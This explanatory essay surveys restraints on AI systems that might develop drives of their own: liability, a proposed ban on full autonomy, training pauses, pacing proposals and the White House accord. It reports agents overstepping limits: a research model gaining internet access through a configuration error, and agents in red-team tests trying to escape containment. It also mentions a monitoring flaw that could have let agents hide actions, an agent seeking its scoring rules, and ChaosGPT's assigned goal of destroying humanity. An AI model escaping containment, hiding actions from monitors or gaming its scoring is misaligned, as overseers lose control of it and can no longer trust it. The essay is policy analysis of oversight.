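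Anthropic's constitution could therefore give Claude mild drives, on the fourth rung of the ladder, because care for people can be an end that lasts across tasks. To keep these drives from leading to a struggle for control, Claude is meant to put human oversight ahead of its other values during the current period of AI development. If training works as intended, Claude might object to an instruction to stop but wouldn't resist it. This is safer than a drive with no such limit, though more complicated than having no drive. OpenAI's approach avoids that complication in theory, but the July attack on Hugging Face showed that OpenAI's agents could still develop aims that weren't in their instructions.

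### How few builders would be enough?

Suppose five companies can build a capable AI with dangerous drives, and each has a 2 per cent chance of doing so in a given year. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one does it is

1 − 0.98<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.10

With 200 groups instead of five, the chance rises to about 98 per cent. So if the technology becomes widely available, somebody would probably build such a system even if almost everybody else refused.

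But a driven system won't necessarily have much effect just because someone builds it. In April 2023 an anonymous programmer set up an agent called ChaosGPT and told it to destroy humanity. It searched the web for powerful weapons and posted on Twitter. It had an assigned goal rather than a drive, but the case still shows that someone was willing to try, and that a weak system with a terrible goal may accomplish very little.

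A leading developer could have a much larger effect. If it unknowingly trained a drive into its best model, millions of customers might use copies with the same drive, and the developer might use the model to build the next one. Smaller groups would matter more if they could download and modify models nearly as capable as the best. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reports that safety advocates have long worried about such models because users can customise them in ways that leave few guardrails.

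### Liability and a ban on full autonomy

Liability gives firms a reason to avoid software that oversteps, whether from a drive of its own or from pursuing its assignment too eagerly. American law hasn't settled how much AI developers will have to pay. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that a White House group, the Super Intelligence Force, is considering whether existing liability laws can hold developers accountable. The Federal Trade Commission is also investigating several companies. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the group has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. If the 120 days run from the group's announcement on 4 October, the report is due around the start of February 2027.

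Liability works less well for very large disasters. A company worth £10 million can't pay for £10 billion of damage, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent such damage. Liability also doesn't depend on whether an AI's drives or something else caused the harm.

Mitchell and colleagues propose a more direct limit. They divide AI systems into five levels by how much control people have given up, and argue that nobody should build the highest level, where a system can write and run its own code beyond limits set in advance. They find no clear benefit from full autonomy. They also cite a 1980 false alarm in which American computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles on their way, and people discovered the error by comparing different warning systems.

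Mitchell and colleagues' scale measures how much control a system has over the program, not whether it has drives. An agent free to write and run any code might match the invoices and then stop, while a companion that never writes code would rank lower even if it had a drive to keep people talking. Mitchell and colleagues separately list "proactivity", meaning goal-directed behaviour that the user didn't directly specify. This is much closer to a drive, but they don't base their ban on it.

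As of December 2026, coding agents that write and run programs are ordinary commercial products, though many work within limits set by their developers. The proposed ban would reduce the damage a driven system could do, but it wouldn't prevent developers from giving drives to a less autonomous system.

### Pauses and calls for pacing

OpenAI has shown that a leading developer can pause training. Rodriguez says it stopped its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that Astra was extremely good at hacking. It stopped training its most capable models again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the second pause ended on 1 October.

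OpenAI used those 11 days mainly to improve containment. It had agents try to escape their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and blocked internet access. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research reported on an earlier review that had also found weaknesses, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this. Better containment limits what an agent can do, whether it has drives of its own or is merely over-eager, but it doesn't remove those drives.

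Anthropic has also slowed down. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company was delaying the initial training of a new model by at least six weeks to improve safety. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* quotes him calling the delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay limits drives only if researchers use the extra time to find and remove them.

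In July 2026, 1,171 people at leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. They didn't ask for an immediate pause. They argued that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. The pump makers face the same problem on a smaller scale.

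Amodei now wants Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next. This would give people time to look for drives before the model could pass them on. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI have instead called for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, because even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control. These limits would also apply to systems without drives.

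None of these proposals had become law by early December. Ya Libnan reports that White House adviser David Sacks dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", because large companies could afford the costs more easily than small ones. Companies that agree to slow down together could also face legal trouble, because joint safety agreements may break competition law, a risk that the lawyers Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026) address in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*.

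### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a joint commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with President Trump on 29 September. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* describes four layers of oversight. Companies monitor their models, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor assesses it, and a committee of independent directors reviews the results. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties, and no government agency supervises it.

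The companies met administration officials on 3 December to set dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they agreed to form internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year. They also committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have their board committees meet by then.

Of these restraints, the accord comes closest to addressing drives directly, because the companies have agreed to monitor their models' alignment and ensure the models don't enter computer systems in unexpected ways. An auditor might notice an agent looking for its scoring rules during a payroll job. But the accord doesn't forbid developers from giving AI drives, and an auditor could easily miss a drive that didn't involve entering a computer system, such as an AI companion's tendency to prolong conversations.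 The accord also doesn't cover the many smaller developers who haven't signed it, including anyone who downloads a model and trains it to have goals of its own.
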